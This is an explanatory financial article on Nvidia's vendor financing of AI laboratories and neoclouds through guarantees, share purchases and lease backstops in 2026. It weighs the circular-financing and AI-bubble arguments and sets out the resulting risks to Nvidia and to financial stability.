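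The statement changed little for Ohio, because the guarantees there already depended on finished buildings and active leases. It could matter more for neoclouds. A company that can first arrange its own financing needs Nvidia's help less, so strict conditions would exclude some of the weakest borrowers. But those conditions would not protect Nvidia if a well-financed data center opened on time and then could not find tenants.

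### "We're not making loans"

Kress answered the charge of circular financing in August. "We're not making loans," she said of the backstops for neoclouds, adding that independent lenders still judged each project on its merits. She said Nvidia gets paid twice, once for the hardware and again through its share of the rent.

She acknowledged that some people would call the support for AI laboratories circular. But she argued that the laboratories had more demand than they could serve, that their shares would earn Nvidia excellent returns, and that other customers could use the same systems if one laboratory failed.

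The Financial Times, by contrast, described this as ordinary vendor financing. The label clearly fits the longer payment terms. It also fits the guarantees fairly well, because Nvidia accepts the risk of default even though someone else supplies the cash, and Lucent's commitments also included guarantees. It does not fit the share purchases, which create no debt.

Kress's explanation also weakens her point about independent lenders. She said Nvidia's backstop "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project." Lenders may well examine each neocloud carefully, but their assessment includes Nvidia's promise to pay.

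Her point about moving the systems to other customers is stronger when only one company is in trouble. In a shortage, another customer would quickly take a bankrupt laboratory's chips. The Ohio lease is harder to transfer because Nvidia would need a tenant for that particular site. In its August filing, Nvidia warned that it might not find one on acceptable terms.

Nvidia also wants other investors to carry more of the cost. In August it signed memoranda of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. That is about 1.4 times Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to October 2026. Nvidia cautioned that the memoranda might not lead to final agreements.

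If the plan works, the financing will be less circular because less of the money will be Nvidia's. But Nvidia may offer "limited residual-value support" on some projects, which means it would cover part of the loss if equipment turned out to be worth less than expected at the end of a contract. For example, if investors expected a $10 billion set of systems to be worth $3 billion after five years and it sold for only $1 billion, Nvidia might have to pay some of the $2 billion difference.

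Guaranteeing the value of used systems would give Nvidia a direct stake in the debate over how long its chips last. It would lose money if the systems' useful life proved shorter than estimated, and its own new products could make them obsolete.

### Doubts inside Nvidia, and the price of chips

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that some people inside Nvidia had doubts about the financing, and that the company had intended some of the deals to keep chip prices high. In August, while he was still chief executive, Huang had told analysts that his only regret about investing in the laboratories was that he had not invested "more and sooner."

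A simplified example shows how Nvidia can invest in a customer instead of cutting its price. Nvidia says it can earn about $40 billion in revenue from each gigawatt of its newest systems, called Vera Rubin. Suppose a laboratory can afford only $36 billion. Nvidia could offer a 10 percent discount, but it would lose $4 billion of revenue and other buyers would ask for the same price. If Nvidia instead bought $4 billion of the laboratory's shares, it would give up the same amount of cash but still report $40 billion of revenue, and it would own shares that might rise in value.

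If some of the deals work this way, Nvidia's gross margin overstates its pricing power. Nvidia records its help to the customer as an investment on the balance sheet, or discloses it in a note about guarantees, instead of subtracting it from the price. This accounting is proper if Nvidia pays a fair price for the shares.

The motive is plausible because Nvidia cannot make enough systems. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of sales in fiscal 2028, but that supply would limit growth to about 70 percent. As long as supply limits how many systems Nvidia can sell, giving some buyers more money mostly changes who gets the systems and how much they pay. The shortage is also the best argument against the idea that Nvidia's support is propping up its sales volume today, because if a supported laboratory dropped out, another customer would probably take its place.

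Competition is another possible explanation. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips. Huang replied that he expected both to use Nvidia's systems for a long time, but the Ohio agreement goes further and reserves the campus for Nvidia equipment. Tunguz notes that neoclouds, unlike the hyperscalers, do not develop competing chips. Nvidia may be paying partly to keep a large group of buyers that its rivals would find hard to win.

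### What Nvidia could disclose

Nobody outside Nvidia can say how much of its revenue depends on this support. Kress came closest to giving a figure in August, when she said that laboratories likely to receive help from Nvidia's balance sheet would account for roughly a quarter of its business the next year. Even if sales stopped growing at the October quarter's level, that share would be about $116 billion a year.

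That figure could be too high, because the laboratories would surely buy some of those systems without help. Kress said the unnamed laboratory had already secured substantial capacity on its own. But the figure could also be too low, because her estimate left out neoclouds with other tenants. She said that investment-grade customers, or customers backed by one, would use the remaining systems. She did not say whether Nvidia, which is investment grade, could count as the backer.

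Nvidia's sales categories do little to show how much of its revenue comes from customers it supports. According to Tunguz, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the October quarter and everyone else bought $47.5 billion. The second group includes neoclouds and laboratories that receive support, but also manufacturers, banks and government projects that may receive none. Hyperscalers buy some of their chips to serve laboratories in which Nvidia has invested.

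The most useful disclosure would be the revenue from every customer that had received shares, guarantees, backstops or longer payment terms from Nvidia, including revenue from chips the customer used through a cloud company. Nvidia already traces some of this revenue. In its August filing, it estimated that one unnamed AI company had contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers, and publishing that amount would be a good start.

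Nvidia could also report how much of its equity spending goes to customers, how much revenue it booked on terms longer than 90 days, and how much unsold neocloud capacity it is renting. The last figure would be an early warning, because it should rise before neoclouds start to miss payments.

None of this would show what customers would have bought without Nvidia's help. Stricter conditions for neoclouds may eventually provide some evidence. Tunguz notes that the share of data center sales going to buyers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3 percent to 44.1 percent in the October quarter, and links the dip to tighter financing. But sales to those buyers rose 18 percent from the previous quarter, and the quarter ended before Kress announced the conditions. A better test will come when Nvidia can make enough chips that customers without its support no longer have to wait.

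## What the financing implies about an AI bubble

In a bubble, prices and investment rise further than later income can justify. Critics who think Nvidia is contributing to one say its money and guarantees let AI laboratories and neoclouds order more chips. In their account, these orders raise Nvidia's sales and make AI look like a safe investment, so share prices rise and lenders finance more data centers, which need still more chips. This cycle depends on end demand, the spending on AI services by people and businesses other than chip makers, clouds and laboratories. If end demand falls short of expectations, orders, share prices and lending fall together, as they did in the telecom crash.

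The claim that Nvidia's money adds to its total sales is the weakest step in the argument while chips are scarce. But the data centers that Nvidia is helping to finance today will need chips later. The first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus is not due until 2028 at the earliest, and a shortage in 2026 is poor evidence that chips will still be scarce then.

### Debt and share prices

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of the year's investment-grade bond issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

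Nvidia's support probably explains only a small part of this debt. Large technology companies with good credit issued most of it, and they can borrow without Nvidia's help. They are borrowing because their spending has outgrown their cash. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Chip makers, by contrast, still fund their expansion internally, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

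The link from orders to share prices is looser. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had roughly doubled in a year, and it raised its sales target for fiscal 2028 by tens of billions of dollars. Yet its shares had fallen more than 36 percent in a month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive that month may have contributed to the fall, but it still shows that record sales do not guarantee a rising share price.

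### The case that Nvidia is filling a gap

Nvidia's defenders accept most of these facts but explain them differently. They argue that the demand already exists but capital is short, because banks hesitate to rely on a young AI laboratory to pay rent for decades. In their view, Nvidia can reasonably take that risk because it knows the computing market better than banks do and earns money on the chips as well as the financing. Once the laboratory has a record of profits, it can borrow on its own and Nvidia can withdraw.

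Full order books are consistent with Nvidia filling a temporary gap, but equally consistent with a bubble, since customers also order heavily when they are too optimistic. If the gap is temporary, the laboratories' revenue should catch up with their costs in later years and they should need less help, whereas if Nvidia is feeding a bubble, its support will have to keep growing to sustain the same level of orders. That support grew enormously in 2026, but the laboratories were growing quickly too, so it is too early to tell from the support alone which is happening.

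### Who pays in the end

Anthropic's figures are the best evidence for Nvidia's side. Citing a securities filing, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. The net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. But quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third.

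OpenAI's position is weaker. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, its customers covered slightly less than half of its costs. Those costs include research on future models, so the loss does not mean that OpenAI loses money each time someone uses ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Nvidia's largest guarantee is for the laboratory with the bigger operating losses and, on the latest figures, the slower growth.

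Together the two labs took in $27 billion in the quarter, about 25% of Nvidia's data center revenue over roughly the same period. The comparison is crude, because chips last for years and hyperscalers also use them for search, advertising and their own AI products. But it suggests that spending by AI users will have to grow a great deal to support chip purchases at the current rate.

Even a laboratory's revenue is not all end demand. Suppose a start-up raises $100 million from investors and spends $70 million of it on a laboratory's models. The laboratory records the same revenue whether or not the start-up has customers of its own. If hospitals pay the start-up for a service built on those models, the demand comes from outside the AI industry. If the start-up has hardly any customers, the $70 million is investors' money that has passed through one more company, and the spending will stop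 when the investors stop funding it.

As proof of demand, Kress said in August that venture investors had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that those companies spend roughly 70 percent of such money on computing, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*. That would be about $280 billion, well above Nvidia's revenue of roughly $180 billion for the half-year to July. The companies will spread the spending over a longer period, and only part of it will reach Nvidia. But venture funding reflects investors' confidence in AI, which would disappear if a bubble burst.

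Kress also said that nearly 20 companies built on Nvidia's systems now had annualized revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in the last quarter of 2025. This is better evidence, though it has the same weakness. One of her examples, Figma, sells design software to ordinary businesses, but another, Together AI, rents computing to AI developers, some of whom may themselves depend on investors' money.

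Hyperscalers are a more secure source of demand. They bought $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center sales in the July quarter, or 55 percent, and a slightly larger share in the October quarter. Most of their income comes from advertising, shopping, software and other businesses that existed before the AI boom. Kress presented Nvidia's growing sales to other customers as healthy diversification, and they do make Nvidia less dependent on a few giants. But they also support the bubble argument, because the customers that need Nvidia's support are mostly not hyperscalers.

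Hyperscalers also depend on the laboratories to some extent. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic can meet them only if it grows much larger or keeps raising money. A hyperscaler that buys chips to serve such a contract is relying on the laboratory's future customers, even though it pays Nvidia promptly from its own funds.

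About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The three-quarters of businesses that don't yet use AI could become customers, but companies that see no effect on their profits may be reluctant to spend much more. The surveys show that AI has real customers, but not that there will be enough of them for the data centers now under construction.

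### How losses would reach Nvidia

Lenders estimate the cost of a guarantee with a simple formula:

Expected loss = chance of default × exposure × share not recovered

In a hypothetical example, Nvidia has guaranteed $20 billion of a laboratory's rent. In good times, the laboratory has a 5 percent chance of default, and Nvidia would recover most of the money by finding another tenant. In a slump, default is much more likely and other tenants are scarce.

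| | Chance of default | Exposure | Share not recovered | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 5 percent | $20 billion | 30 percent | $0.3 billion |
| Slump | 40 percent | $20 billion | 80 percent | $6.4 billion |

The guarantee is the same size in both rows, but the expected loss is 21 times larger in the slump. An estimate based on average conditions would be too low, because the chance of default and the share not recovered rise together. If there is a 10 percent chance of a slump, the average chance of default is 8.5 percent and the average share not recovered is 35 percent, which gives an expected loss of about $0.6 billion. The correct figure is 90 percent of $0.3 billion plus 10 percent of $6.4 billion, or about $0.9 billion. Bankers call a related problem wrong-way risk, in which exposure to a borrower is most costly when the borrower is most likely to fail.

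The slump would hurt Nvidia in other ways. If it also owned $10 billion of the laboratory's shares and they lost 70 percent of their value, it would lose another $7 billion. If the laboratory canceled $10 billion of orders that nobody else wanted, Nvidia would lose $7.2 billion of gross profit at a 72 percent margin. Its losses would total $20.6 billion, with less than a third coming from the guarantee.

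The same connection raises Nvidia's profits while the boom lasts. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia recorded $7.77 billion of net gains on its shareholdings, equal before tax to about 13 percent of its net income. The gains raised earnings under standard accounting rules to $2.46 a share, above the $2.22 on Nvidia's adjusted measure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. When a private company sells new shares at a higher price, an existing shareholder can generally revalue its stake and record a gain without receiving cash. Nvidia's investment in a funding round can therefore help set the price at which it revalues the shares it already holds. Some of the gains may have come from companies that do not buy its chips, but in a slump, any that came from customers would reverse as sales fell.

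Investors have begun to price these risks through credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial said that reports of the OpenAI guarantees in July raised the price of five-year swaps on Nvidia from 40 to 82 basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt rose from $40,000 to $82,000. If lenders would recover 40 percent after a default, a common assumption, the new price implies roughly a 1.4 percent chance of default each year, up from 0.7 percent. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of swaps also want a profit.

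Birmingham said the same reports cut Nvidia's market value by about $250 billion, more than twice the cap on the guarantee that Nvidia signed in August. Investors may have expected a larger promise or concluded that OpenAI was in worse shape than they had thought. Their reaction contradicts the simplest version of the bubble argument, that more supplier money raises the share price.

S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, warned in November that it might downgrade Nvidia, citing governance rather than customer financing. *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade* (Morales, 2026) reports that, after Huang's resignation and return, the agency said board members "may have compromised their independence." The warning is therefore no evidence that the guarantees have damaged Nvidia's credit. A downgrade could still raise a neocloud's borrowing costs, even if its own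 finances were unchanged, because lenders would have less confidence in Nvidia's guarantee.

### Whether the damage could spread

Official institutions sounded more worried as 2026 went on. In April, the IMF said that some AI firms relied increasingly on circular financing but that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently." In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that companies often disclose little about the terms of such deals and might pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). Two lenders could then each expect to seize the same chips after a default, leaving at least one with less protection than it thinks.

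The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 described how chip makers guarantee the future value of chips that their customers use as collateral, and often buy shares in those customers, making the financing circular. According to a summary by 樊 (2026) for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *美联储重磅报告*, the report concluded that the companies giving this support may be much more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. The Fed also thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom, although strong cash flow had limited hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year.

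The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large companies, including Nvidia. It cautioned that this total is not directly comparable with debt. Much of it is promises by buyers, such as contracts that require a company to pay for something even if it doesn't use it. Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees in October would be about 4 percent of the total, so the Fed's concern extends well beyond suppliers' support for their customers.

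Losses would fall on many investors outside the technology industry. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data center debt, Lichtenberg reports, and the largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, utilities and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that the opacity of the arrangements "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts." Investors who cannot tell which companies are in danger may sell shares in all of them.

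Concern rose similarly in the Fed's survey of market professionals, where 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system in the autumn, up from 50 percent in the spring. The autumn survey had only 23 respondents, and the spring survey, published in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, had 20. Respondents were also thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks and high share prices, as 樊 notes, so the figure does not measure concern about circular financing alone.

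On November 26, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and warned that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month before partly recovering, and the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited. This was only a partial test of whether stress would spread, because share prices fell while orders were still rising. A fall in end demand would also affect borrowers' ability to pay.

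The Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, likened Nvidia's vendor financing to a tower in the game Jenga, in which players pull out blocks until the tower falls. The comparison implies that the deals depend on one another, so one customer's failure could bring down the rest. If an AI laboratory failed, for example, it would stop paying its cloud company, which might then default on its loans and cancel its orders for chips.

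Nvidia could lose a few of the customers it finances without much trouble, provided demand held up elsewhere. Most of its data center sales are to hyperscalers, and other customers are waiting for chips. If every guarantee came due at once, Nvidia would owe about two quarters' net income at the July quarter's pace. But if end demand fell across the industry, the hyperscalers would cut their orders too, and Nvidia would have to meet its guarantees from much smaller profits.
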